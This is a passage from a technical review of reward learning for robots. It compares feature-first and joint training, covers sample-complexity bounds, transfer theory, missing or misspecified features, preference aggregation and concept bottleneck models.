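PREC's lead over separate reward models disappeared as each user labelled more clips. Statistical theory predicts roughly this pattern, because ready-made features leave fewer unknowns to estimate from each user's feedback, and this matters most when there is little feedback.

### Why a small reward head needs fewer comparisons

Once a robot has the right features, all it has to learn from the owner is how much weight each one deserves. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how the error in those weights shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum θ* · φ(x) of features that are known and fixed, and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. The learner picks the weights θ̂ that make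 the observed answers most probable. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Number of features |
| n | Number of comparisons |
| δ | Chance that the bound fails |
| B, L | Greatest possible lengths of the weight vector and the feature vector |
| γ | 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which is small when some answers are nearly certain in advance |
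| Σ | Average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is the difference between the two options' features |
| λ | A small positive number, needed when the comparisons leave some combination of features untested |
| C | A constant |

The length on the left is √(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e), where e is the error in the weights and I is the identity matrix. An error therefore counts more if it involves features on which the compared options differed a lot.

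The most important part of the bound is d/n, so for the same error, the number of comparisons (n) has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of features (d). In the SIRL simulations, the arm's trajectories had 2,037 raw numbers, but the true reward depended on four features. With δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is 3, so d + log(1/δ) is 7 for the four features and 2,040 for the raw numbers. If nothing else changed, a linear reward on the raw numbers would need about 290 times as many comparisons as one on the four features. This is only a rough guide to joint learning, since a deep network doesn't necessarily need more data for every extra parameter.

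Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. For some feature sets, any method's choices will fall short of the best behaviour by at least a constant times √(d/n). Adding irrelevant features can therefore increase the amount of human feedback needed, even if those features are accurate.

The size of γ can matter as much as the number of features. It is about 0.20 when LB = 1 and 0.045 when LB = 3. Because the bound contains γ², LB = 3 needs about 19 times as many comparisons as LB = 1. When one option is far better than the other, the owner almost always picks it, so the answer reveals little about the exact weights.

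The bound also reflects the ambiguity between the mug's horizontal distance and its height. The two always changed together, so every z was a multiple of (1, 1), and multiplying the error in the learned weights, (−0.5, 0.5), by any such z gives zero. Σ therefore adds nothing to the length of the error, and the bound permits the mistake however many comparisons the owner answers. (The paper also requires the weights to sum to zero, but adding a constant feature satisfies this without changing any preference.)

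Zhu and colleagues show that a policy trained on the best-fitting weights can do badly for this kind of reason. In their example, which has four actions to choose from, such a policy loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, no matter how many comparisons are collected. Their remedy is pessimism, which scores each policy using the worst weights still compatible with the answers.

Suppose the robot knows that both weights in the mug example lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The lift-only plan (0, 4) earns 0 if only distance matters, as does the sideways-only plan (2, 0) if only height matters. Moving equally in both directions earns 1.33 whatever the weights are, so a pessimistic robot chooses that plan. Its true reward is 1.33, compared with 0 for lifting and 2 for moving sideways.

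### Features learned from other people's tasks

The bound takes the features as given, but somebody has to provide the data that teach them. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider features learned from T earlier tasks with n₁ examples each. In the first stage, the learner fits one shared set of k features and a separate list of weights for each task, all at once. It then freezes the features and fits k new weights to n₂ examples of a new task. When the features are linear combinations of d raw measurements, the error on the new task is proportional to

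dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂,

compared with d/n₂ for learning the new task from scratch.

Suppose there are 100 raw measurements, 4 features and 50 earlier users who gave 500 examples each. If the new user gives 40 examples, the formula comes to 0.016 + 0.1 = 0.116. Without the shared features, the new user would have to give about 860 examples to get the same value. (The numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.)

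The first stage is a form of joint learning, in which nobody labels a feature. The theory therefore supports sharing features between users, but it doesn't specifically support having people label them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, emphasise that their learner likewise gets no direct signal about the features. They also prove a bound on the second stage that holds for frozen features from any source. It adds the error caused by imperfect features to the error from fitting the head. The head would be just as easy to fit on features taught by people, so those features have an advantage only if they are more accurate or easier to obtain.

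Du and colleagues analyse numerical targets, while Tripuraneni and colleagues also cover logistic regression, which is closer to preference comparisons. For features that are linear combinations of the raw measurements, their bound is, up to logarithms,

(1/ν) · (√(dk²/(n₁T)) + √(k/n₁)) + √(k/n₂),

compared with √(d/n₂) without the earlier tasks.

ν measures task diversity, or how well the earlier tasks cover the features that a new one might need. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ, where w is a task's list of weights. Suppose the features are distance from the laptop and height above the table. If half the earlier users care only about distance and half only about height, ν is 0.5. If 98% care only about distance and 2% only about height, ν is 0.02, and the first part of the bound becomes 25 times as large. That part shrinks only with the square root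 of n₁, so offsetting the increase would take 625 times as many examples per user. If nobody cares about height, ν is zero. The learner then can't distinguish the real height feature from a spurious one, and the bound gives no guarantee for a new user who cares about height.

Both theorems also assume that a single set of features underlies every task, and that the number of examples from each earlier task exceeds the number of raw measurements by some constant factor. One SIRL baseline learned from fifty people's preferences, with only 20 comparisons from each person. This was so far outside the theorems' conditions that its poor results don't contradict them. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) continues the research on these conditions.

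### How many users repay the cost of the features?

Suppose it takes F queries to teach a set of features once. Each user then answers m comparisons to get a good reward, instead of the n comparisons needed without the features. For K users, feature-first learning takes F + Km queries in total and separate learning takes Kn. Feature-first learning needs fewer when

K > F / (n − m).

With hypothetical values of F = 1,000, n = 190 and m = 60, the right-hand side is 7.7, so feature-first learning needs less total human feedback once there are at least eight users.

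| Users | Queries with features taught first | Queries with separate learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 190 |
| 7 | 1,420 | 1,330 |
| 8 | 1,480 | 1,520 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 9,500 |

The result depends on how much the features reduce the number of comparisons each user has to answer. If each user still had to answer 150, it would take 26 users to make up for the feedback used to learn the features. If the features didn't reduce the comparisons per user at all, no number of users would be enough.

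The formula also counts every query as the same amount of effort. If the only effort were watching trajectories, 1,000 similarity judgements, with three trajectories each, would equal 1,500 comparisons, and the break-even point would rise to 12 users. A feature trace takes more effort than a similarity judgement, but a robot needs far fewer traces. If one trace took as much effort as ten comparisons, thirty traces for three features would equal 300 comparisons, and three users would be enough to break even.

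Some comparisons also take more effort than others. Christiano and colleagues' Atari clips took seconds to judge, while Tian and colleagues' rankings on a real robot took much longer to collect, so each ranking avoided there saves more time. It may also matter whose time is used, since one paid expert could teach the features, while the comparisons have to come from each user.

Separate learning is a weak baseline, however, because joint training can share features too. Suppose that pooling everyone's comparisons reduced the number needed per user from 190 to 80. Feature-first learning would then save only 20 comparisons per user, so it would need more than 50 users to make up for its 1,000 initial queries. The pooled method needs no separate queries for features, because the same comparisons train both its features and its users' rewards. But features learned from unlabelled behaviour, like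 those in PREC, need no queries either, so they save human effort from the first user if they reduce the number of comparisons at all.

### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

How much features reduce the number of comparisons needed depends on how well they match what people care about. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether more human-like representations make human values quicker and safer to learn. The study used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty.

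A simulated agent then repeatedly chose from a random selection of actions and received the chosen action's average rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. It learned for 1,000 steps using 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning.

The agent's representation was a kernel, here a table of the similarity between every pair of actions. If the agent gets a low reward for stealing a quarter, it also lowers its estimates for actions that the table lists as similar. The table stayed fixed while the agent learned. Wynn and colleagues took tables from 20 language models and compared them with people's average similarity ratings for all 1,225 pairs. Alignment, measured as the rank correlation between the two, ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

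The next table shows how alignment correlated with the agents' performance for five of the ten qualities. A bad action is one that people rated below 50.

| Quality | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.631 | −0.691 |
| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.610 | −0.506 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | −0.180 | 0.353 | −0.340 |
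| Honesty | 0.075 | −0.122 | 0.405 | −0.293 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.174 | −0.241 | 0.222 |

Better-aligned agents generally did better on new actions, except on difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suggest varies too much from person to person. The evidence that human-like representations make learning safer is weaker. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, better-aligned agents took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these actions were mostly just below the cutoff of 50, and that the same agents took far fewer severely bad ones.

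These correlations don't show that alignment caused the better performance, because a language model with more human-like similarities may also be larger or know more about ethics. But Wynn and colleagues also changed the representations directly by blending each model's table with the human one in increasing proportions, and performance improved for every model. That is causal evidence, at least for this task and this learner (kernel regression). The reason for the improvement is less clear. People may rate two thefts as similar partly because both are wrong, in which case the human table already contains some of the moral judgements the agent is supposed to learn.

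The evidence for quicker learning comes from a separate simulation with invented morality scores and three learners (support vector regression, kernel regression and Gaussian process regression). In over 2,300 runs, the researchers corrupted a perfectly aligned table to different degrees. Alignment's correlation with the number of steps to convergence was between −0.61 and −0.74, depending on the learner, and its correlation with immoral actions was between −0.70 and −0.80. With enough corruption, the agents did worse than a baseline that learned about each action separately. This too is causal evidence, but the researchers had calculated the perfect table from the scores that the agent had to learn, so its similarities already contained much of the answer.

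A control experiment showed that human-like similarity isn't best for every task. It used another table, in which actions were similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. While learning morality, the agent with the human table took 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps, compared with 594 for the agent with the length table. When the reward was the length of the description, the agent with the length table earned a higher average reward during learning, 80.4 against 70.2.

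The effect was also small when language models chose the actions themselves after reading a list of earlier actions and rewards. Across nine models, alignment correlated at only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral actions. Most models averaged less than one immoral action, which left little room for improvement.

None of these experiments compared feature-first learning with joint learning, because none of the agents could change its representation. The table of human similarity judgements took 28,000 ratings, while rating all 50 actions on all ten qualities took 10,000. A table from a language model requires no human ratings, so any reduction in human feedback would have to come from using models whose similarities are already close enough to people's.

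### The U-shaped result

Representations very different from people's may also make learning efficient. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that models would learn well from a few examples if their representations were either very similar to people's or very different, and worst in between.

In one theoretical model, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as whether it is closer to A than to B. The answer implied by the student's own representation differs from the teacher's with probability ε. The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/(1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

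| Chance of the opposite answer, ε | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

A robot whose feature is closeness to the laptop can serve an owner who thinks in terms of distance, because the reward head only has to give the feature a negative weight. Similarly, a student who disagrees with the teacher on 90% of true-or-false questions can match the teacher on 90% of them by reversing every answer.

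Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 existing vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They trained small classifiers on each model's features with 1 to 80 examples of each type of object. The five models most aligned with people did far better than the five least aligned and the five closest to average. They also report that models with low alignment learned better than models with medium alignment, even after correcting for accuracy on the pre-training images. More aligned models were also more robust to unusual photographs and to drawings of familiar objects. They conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from limited data.

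The low end of the U may mean different things in the theory and the experiment. In the theory, a model at the low end disagrees with people more than half the time. The worst case is a model whose representation is unrelated to people's, which would agree with them about half the time. But in the experiment, low alignment meant low compared with the other vision models, and those models could still agree with people on more than half of the questions. The theory would then predict that they learn worse than models with average alignment, not better.

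Another possible explanation is that the similarity measure misses useful information. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe work in which most vision models matched people's similarity judgements poorly, but a learned linear transformation could close much of the gap. A linear classifier or reward head can also reweight features, so a model with low measured alignment might still contain the features needed for the task.

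The U-shape doesn't seem to have been independently replicated. Muttenthaler and colleagues restate the finding in their survey, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths co-wrote it. The original experiment was correlational and involved classifying images, so it is only indirect evidence about how many comparisons it would take to learn a reward.

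## What happens when the features secured first are wrong or incomplete?

The theorems on sample efficiency assume that the features cover everything the owner cares about. If a robot freezes a set that leaves something out, the reward head has to fit the owner's feedback using only the features in that set, so it gives them the wrong weights.

### One missing feature

Suppose the owner's true reward is f₁ + 2f₂, where f₁ is the mug's distance from the laptop and f₂ is its distance from the owner. Both are measured against a reference position, so they can be negative. The robot's only feature is f₁. During training, the owner sat next to the laptop, so moving the mug away from the laptop usually moved it away from the owner too. On average, f₂ was half of f₁. To keep the arithmetic simple, the owner scores each path instead of comparing paths.

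| Path | f₁ | f₂ | Owner's score | Robot's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Training B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Training C | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Training D | 4 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Deployment E | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Deployment F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment G | 4 | −3 | −2 | 8 |
| Deployment H | 4 | −1 | 2 | 8 |

The least-squares weight on f₁, which minimises the sum of squared errors on the training paths, is Σ(f₁ × score) / Σf₁² = 80/40 = 2, although the true weight is 1. The extra 1 comes from the missing feature f₂, which has a weight of 2 and averages 0.5 units for each unit of f₁ (2 × 0.5 = 1).

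At deployment, the owner sits on the other side of the table, and f₂ averages −0.5f₁. The best weight on f₁ is now 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The robot still uses a weight of 2, so it carries the mug as far from the laptop as it can, towards the owner. More training paths with the owner next to the laptop would only make the robot more certain that the weight is 2.

A learner with both features could find the correct weights from A and B alone, and those weights would fit all eight paths. The training data contain the evidence for f₂, unlike in the example with the mug's horizontal distance and height, but the robot can't use it because its feature set is frozen. A jointly trained network whose raw input included the owner's position could, in principle, have learned f₂ from the same scores.

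### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, derive a general limit on the damage. They assume that the true reward is w* · φ(s), where the weight vector w* has length 1, and that the learner observes Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A can drop features or rescale them. The learner copies a teacher's behaviour until its feature totals match the teacher's, as far as it can observe them, to within ε. The difference between their true performances is then less than

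ε/σ(A) + ρD.

D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The teaching risk, ρ, is the length of the part of w* that A erases. In the example, the true weights of 1 and 2 become 0.45 and 0.89 after scaling. A robot that observes only f₁ therefore has a teaching risk of 0.89, while one that observes only f₂ has a risk of 0.45. A robot that observes both features has a risk of zero.

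σ(A) accounts for features that the robot has but records badly. It is the smallest factor by which A rescales any direction that it doesn't erase. If the robot has both features but records f₂ at a tenth of its proper scale, then ρ is zero but σ(A) is 0.1. A mismatch of 0.05 in the robot's features could then correspond to a performance gap of up to 0.5. Since A is a fixed linear map, the bound doesn't cover irregular errors like those in the features that novices taught to FERL.

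Haug and colleagues also show that better demonstrations may not help. In their example, a corridor has five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and the learner can sense only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the two rightmost cells. To the learner, this looks identical to the worst policy, which goes left and alternates between the two leftmost cells. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a mediocre policy that goes to the middle cell and alternates between it and the cell on its right. The learner might still copy the mirror image, but it would lose less reward.

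The proposed remedy is for the teacher to add features, each time choosing the available one that lowers the teaching risk most. In simulated grids with 100 true features, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. The bound was often too pessimistic, and many learners with a high teaching risk still performed well. But the method requires the teacher to know the true weights and what the learner can observe, and an owner who knew both precisely would have little need for the robot to infer the reward.

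### Optimising an incomplete reward

Haug and colleagues' learner tries to match a teacher. A robot that instead maximizes an incomplete reward can do more harm, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows with a simple model. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The robot's reward increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one.

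One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

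| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, each further gain does more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

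They also prove that utility can eventually fall below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. This requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. A sufficient condition is roughly that the person gains less from the resources needed to increase an attribute as that attribute grows, with the gain eventually shrinking to nothing.

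The result doesn't apply to every omission. The owner loses nothing if the robot can keep the mug away from the laptop without reducing the attributes it ignores. The result also isn't an argument against feature-first learning in particular, because a jointly trained network may also fail to learn something people value, as happened with scratching in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in its reward is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has listed those attributes. In the second, the person regularly changes the reward so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost. In the table, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state.

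They prove that regular changes of this kind keep improving utility until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as the least important included one. The proof assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to respond. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. The result suggests that a small feature set can be acceptable if people keep revising it, which is an argument against freezing features permanently.

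### How can a robot notice that a feature is missing?

In the example with the missing f₂, the owner's scores at deployment would reveal a problem, because no weight on f₁ fits both those scores and the training scores well. On the training paths, a weight of 2 leaves a mean squared error of 4. For all eight paths together, the best weight is 1, and the mean squared error rises to 14.

A robot that only compares possible rewards with one another would not notice when none of them explains the person's input well, because it would still pick the best of a bad set. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue that the robot should also estimate how well any of its possible rewards explains the input. It can then use this estimate to decide how to learn from the input. They demonstrated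 the method on a seven-jointed robot arm that learned from demonstrations and physical corrections.

In the Boltzmann model, β measures the owner's reliability. Suppose the owner chooses between two paths ten times, and the robot's best reward is higher by 1 for one path in each pair. If the owner picks the higher-reward path nine times, the best estimate of β is log(9/1) = 2.2. If the owner picks it only six times, the estimate is log(6/4) = 0.4, and the robot should learn little from the choices with its current features. In the online version of FERL, a low estimate of β triggers a request for a new feature.

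But careless input can look the same. An owner who cares only about the laptop but isn't paying attention might also pick the expected path six times out of ten. Even in the original training data, the robot's errors of 2 points in either direction could be mistaken for sloppy scoring. If the robot mistakes carelessness for a missing feature, it asks the owner to teach something unnecessary, while the opposite mistake leads it to ignore a valid correction.

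Repeating some questions would help distinguish the two explanations. An owner who cares about f₂ should prefer B to A again, while a careless owner may well change the answer. But this check would not catch consistent mistakes, such as misjudging a distance because of the camera angle.

A robot can also be highly confident and wrong. If f₂ had been exactly half of f₁ on every training path, a weight of 2 would have fitted the owner's scores perfectly. The robot would have had no sign of a problem until somebody gave feedback in a situation where f₂ was no longer half of f₁.

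### Three repairs from 2026

Sometimes the right feature is in the set, but the owner's demonstrations give little information about it. Someone who concentrates on keeping a mug away from the laptop may pay little attention to the mug's distance from a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses preference comparisons to fill such gaps.

Their robot first sorts its features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It identifies the neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and the irrelevant ones with a language model. It then adjusts its initial beliefs about the weights by keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, discarding what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assuming that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. After that, it asks whichever question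 should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the questions focus on those automatically.

Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with one or two neglected features at a time. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the method achieved 13.0% more reward than standard active preference learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen task. There, the features neglected in the demonstrations were the distance to a person and whether the utensil was pointing at them.

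In a study with 12 people, the adjusted beliefs again improved the learned reward. Telling participants which feature to concentrate on also helped, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would predict. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected started off worse because it discarded good information. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of concentrating on it peaked early and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

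Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding than giving new demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire). The difference in overall workload was not significant, and the figures came from separate groups of 12 people.

This method can't help a robot whose only feature is f₁, because it assumes the full list of candidate features is available. It corrects only the weights on existing features.

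A different problem arises when the importance of a feature depends on the situation. An owner may care about the mug's distance from the laptop only when the mug is full. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, a paper presented at the Human-Robot Interaction conference in March 2026, propose replacing each original feature φᵢ(s) with a calibrated one,

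φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s).

The calibrated value depends on both the original feature and the rest of the situation s. Suppose the robot's feature is closeness to the laptop, with a value of 0.8. The calibrated value could stay at 0.8 when the mug is full and drop to 0 when it is empty. With a weight of −1, the same position lowers the reward by 0.8 when the mug is full and leaves it unchanged when the mug is empty. An ordinary weighted sum of the original features has to give closeness the same weight in both cases.

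The division of labour resembles that of feature-first learning, because the calibrated features capture the context and the reward weights capture the trade-offs between features. However, s has to contain the information about context. A robot that can't sense whether the mug is full can't make this adjustment. Giving each calibrated feature access to the whole situation also brings back some risk of spurious correlations. If every full mug in the training data were red, for example, the calibration might depend on colour.

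*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method, FLEX, that changes the feature set itself. A person watches the robot and corrects it in words, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the features in three steps:

- It adds a missing feature, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
- It generalises features that are too narrow, for instance from laptops to all electronic devices.
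- It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl.

The robot then uses demonstrations to learn the weights. If its behaviour is still wrong, the person gives another correction and the cycle repeats. The robot learns features before weights in each round, but the features can change between rounds.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a simple navigation world. ALGAE only adds features, the second method starts with an exhaustive list and removes the irrelevant ones, and the third uses a language model to rewrite the whole set in one step. The scores below range from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

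| What was wrong with the features | FLEX | ALGAE | Removal only | One-step rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One was missing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| One was too narrow | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One was irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three problems | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so its lead is unsurprising. In a tougher test, a simulated robot arm received sequences of five corrections, with different objects on the table after each one. FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections and maintained its performance. The alternatives got worse with more corrections, partly because they added spurious features. This suggests that repairing a feature set only by adding to it can create new problems.

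Twelve people also used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method in simulation, and rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant. But FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which FLEX's developers say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If an owner wants the mug kept away from a laptop but doesn't mind it near an old calculator, the robot might avoid both. FLEX also uses corrections only to decide which features matter, so if the owner says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", the robot ignores the request for a larger weight.

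### Can a representation be too detailed?

FLEX both adds and removes features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a more detailed representation can make preferences harder to reconcile. The argument applies when one reward has to explain the pooled preferences of people who disagree.

Suppose three housemates rank three paths for the mug. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these proportions under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) all to equal log 2, or about 0.69. But these differences add up to zero for any reward, so no single reward can fit the pooled preferences, although a separate reward can fit each housemate's ranking.

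Dong and colleagues prove that the error of any learned reward splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p, p_φ) + average KL(p_φ, q).

The excess loss measures how much worse the reward predicts choices than the true pooled probabilities would. For each pair of options, p is the true probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. p_φ is the average of p over all pairs that the representation φ does not distinguish, and q is the probability the reward predicts. KL measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal.

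The first part is the embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that the representation leaves out. In the example with the missing f₂, paths A and B have the same value of f₁, so any reward based only on f₁ predicts that the owner will choose each path half the time. An owner who followed the true reward would pick B 98% of the time. The second part is the agreement cost, which comes from patterns that are present in the representation but that the reward does not reproduce, such as the housemates' cycle.

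If the representation distinguishes all three of the housemates' paths, the embedding loss is zero. The best single reward scores the paths equally, which leaves an agreement cost of 0.057 for each pair. If the representation treats A and C as identical, the cycle disappears and the pooled preferences look evenly split. The agreement cost is then zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057, so the total is the same.

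More generally, Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost. As a representation becomes more detailed, the bound on the embedding loss falls and the bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this with synthetic data and with people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The loss and the agreement cost moved in opposite directions as predicted, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

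If a detailed representation contains everything in a coarser one, a reward head that doesn't use the extra detail can make exactly the same predictions, so the best achievable loss can't rise as detail increases. In the synthetic tests, each representation contained the previous one by construction. A lower total at an intermediate level must therefore result from how the researchers fitted or measured the rewards, and doesn't show that coarser features allow a better reward. Separately, extra features can increase the amount of feedback needed.

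Dong and colleagues also argue that joint training won't reliably find the right level of detail. They analyse a process in which each round trains the representation and reward, then makes high-scoring answers more common in the next round's data. They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of preference cycles is guaranteed to fall, and that the process can stop changing only if the reward gives the same score to every answer still in the data.

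This is weak evidence for feature-first learning. The process stops only at a constant reward because any difference in scores changes the next round's data, and the same would happen with frozen features. In a synthetic test over ten rounds, the total loss rose, but there was no matching test with frozen features. The proofs also don't cover ordinary joint training on a fixed set of comparisons.

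Under the theory, a single owner with consistent preferences has no reason to leave out a feature that matters. If the owner's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a sufficiently detailed representation allows a reward with no excess loss. When members of a household disagree, the more direct remedy is to use separate reward decoders, like PREC's, instead of fitting one reward to everybody. A feature can then remain available to the people who care about it even if the household doesn't agree on its weight.

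## What do comparisons of training order show when the feature labels are the same?

In most of the robot experiments, feature-first and joint methods learned from different human input, so those experiments couldn't isolate the effect of training order. Image classification allows a cleaner test because researchers can give every method the same images, answers, feature labels and network, and vary only the order in which the parts train. In this field, a feature that people have named and labelled is called a concept.

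### Three training orders

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks with two parts. A concept predictor turns an image into a score for each concept, such as the probability that a bird has black wings. A label predictor receives only those scores and predicts the answer, such as the species. The two parts correspond to the features and the reward head of a reward model. Koh and colleagues trained them in three ways:

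- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concept values. The label predictor first receives predicted scores at test time.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor to its scores.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

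As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes sequential training. FERL is sequential because it fits the reward weights to the feature values the robot computes.

The researchers used two datasets. In one, the network graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs. In the other, it identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts. For another bird test, the researchers cut each bird out of its photo, gave every species its own type of background during training, and reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The x-ray columns show root mean square errors.

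| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts | Species, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Standard, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% | 62.7% |

(The standard network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from linear classifiers fitted to its internal features.)

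Joint training did clearly better than the other two orders on bird species, though the standard network did better still. On x-ray grades, joint and sequential training tied. On changed backgrounds, the three orders differed by no more than the variation between training runs, and all of them made far fewer errors than the standard network, so the robustness came from the concept labels and the bottleneck, not from the order of training. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so a concept such as black wings appears against many backgrounds and is less correlated with any one of them. They don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have the same effect.

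Independent training worked best when people could correct the predicted concepts. Replacing two of the predicted x-ray concepts with their true values lowered the grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model had the lowest error, because its label predictor had trained on true values. A joint model with a λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, because its concept scores no longer matched the concepts' meanings.

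The concept labels also reduced the number of x-rays needed. The sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. On birds, however, the joint and standard models were more accurate than the staged ones at every amount of data. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case in which k concepts summarise d input measurements. With many examples, the excess error of independent training, as a fraction of the standard model's, is at most

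((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 measurements, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the limit is 0.10. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. So teaching features helps most when people can label them more reliably than they can judge the final answer.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports nearly equal accuracy for sequential and independent models, which identified 69.9% and 70.4% of birds correctly. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes joint training as often the most accurate, independent training as the best at preserving the concepts' meanings, and sequential training as a compromise.

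### How concept scores leak information

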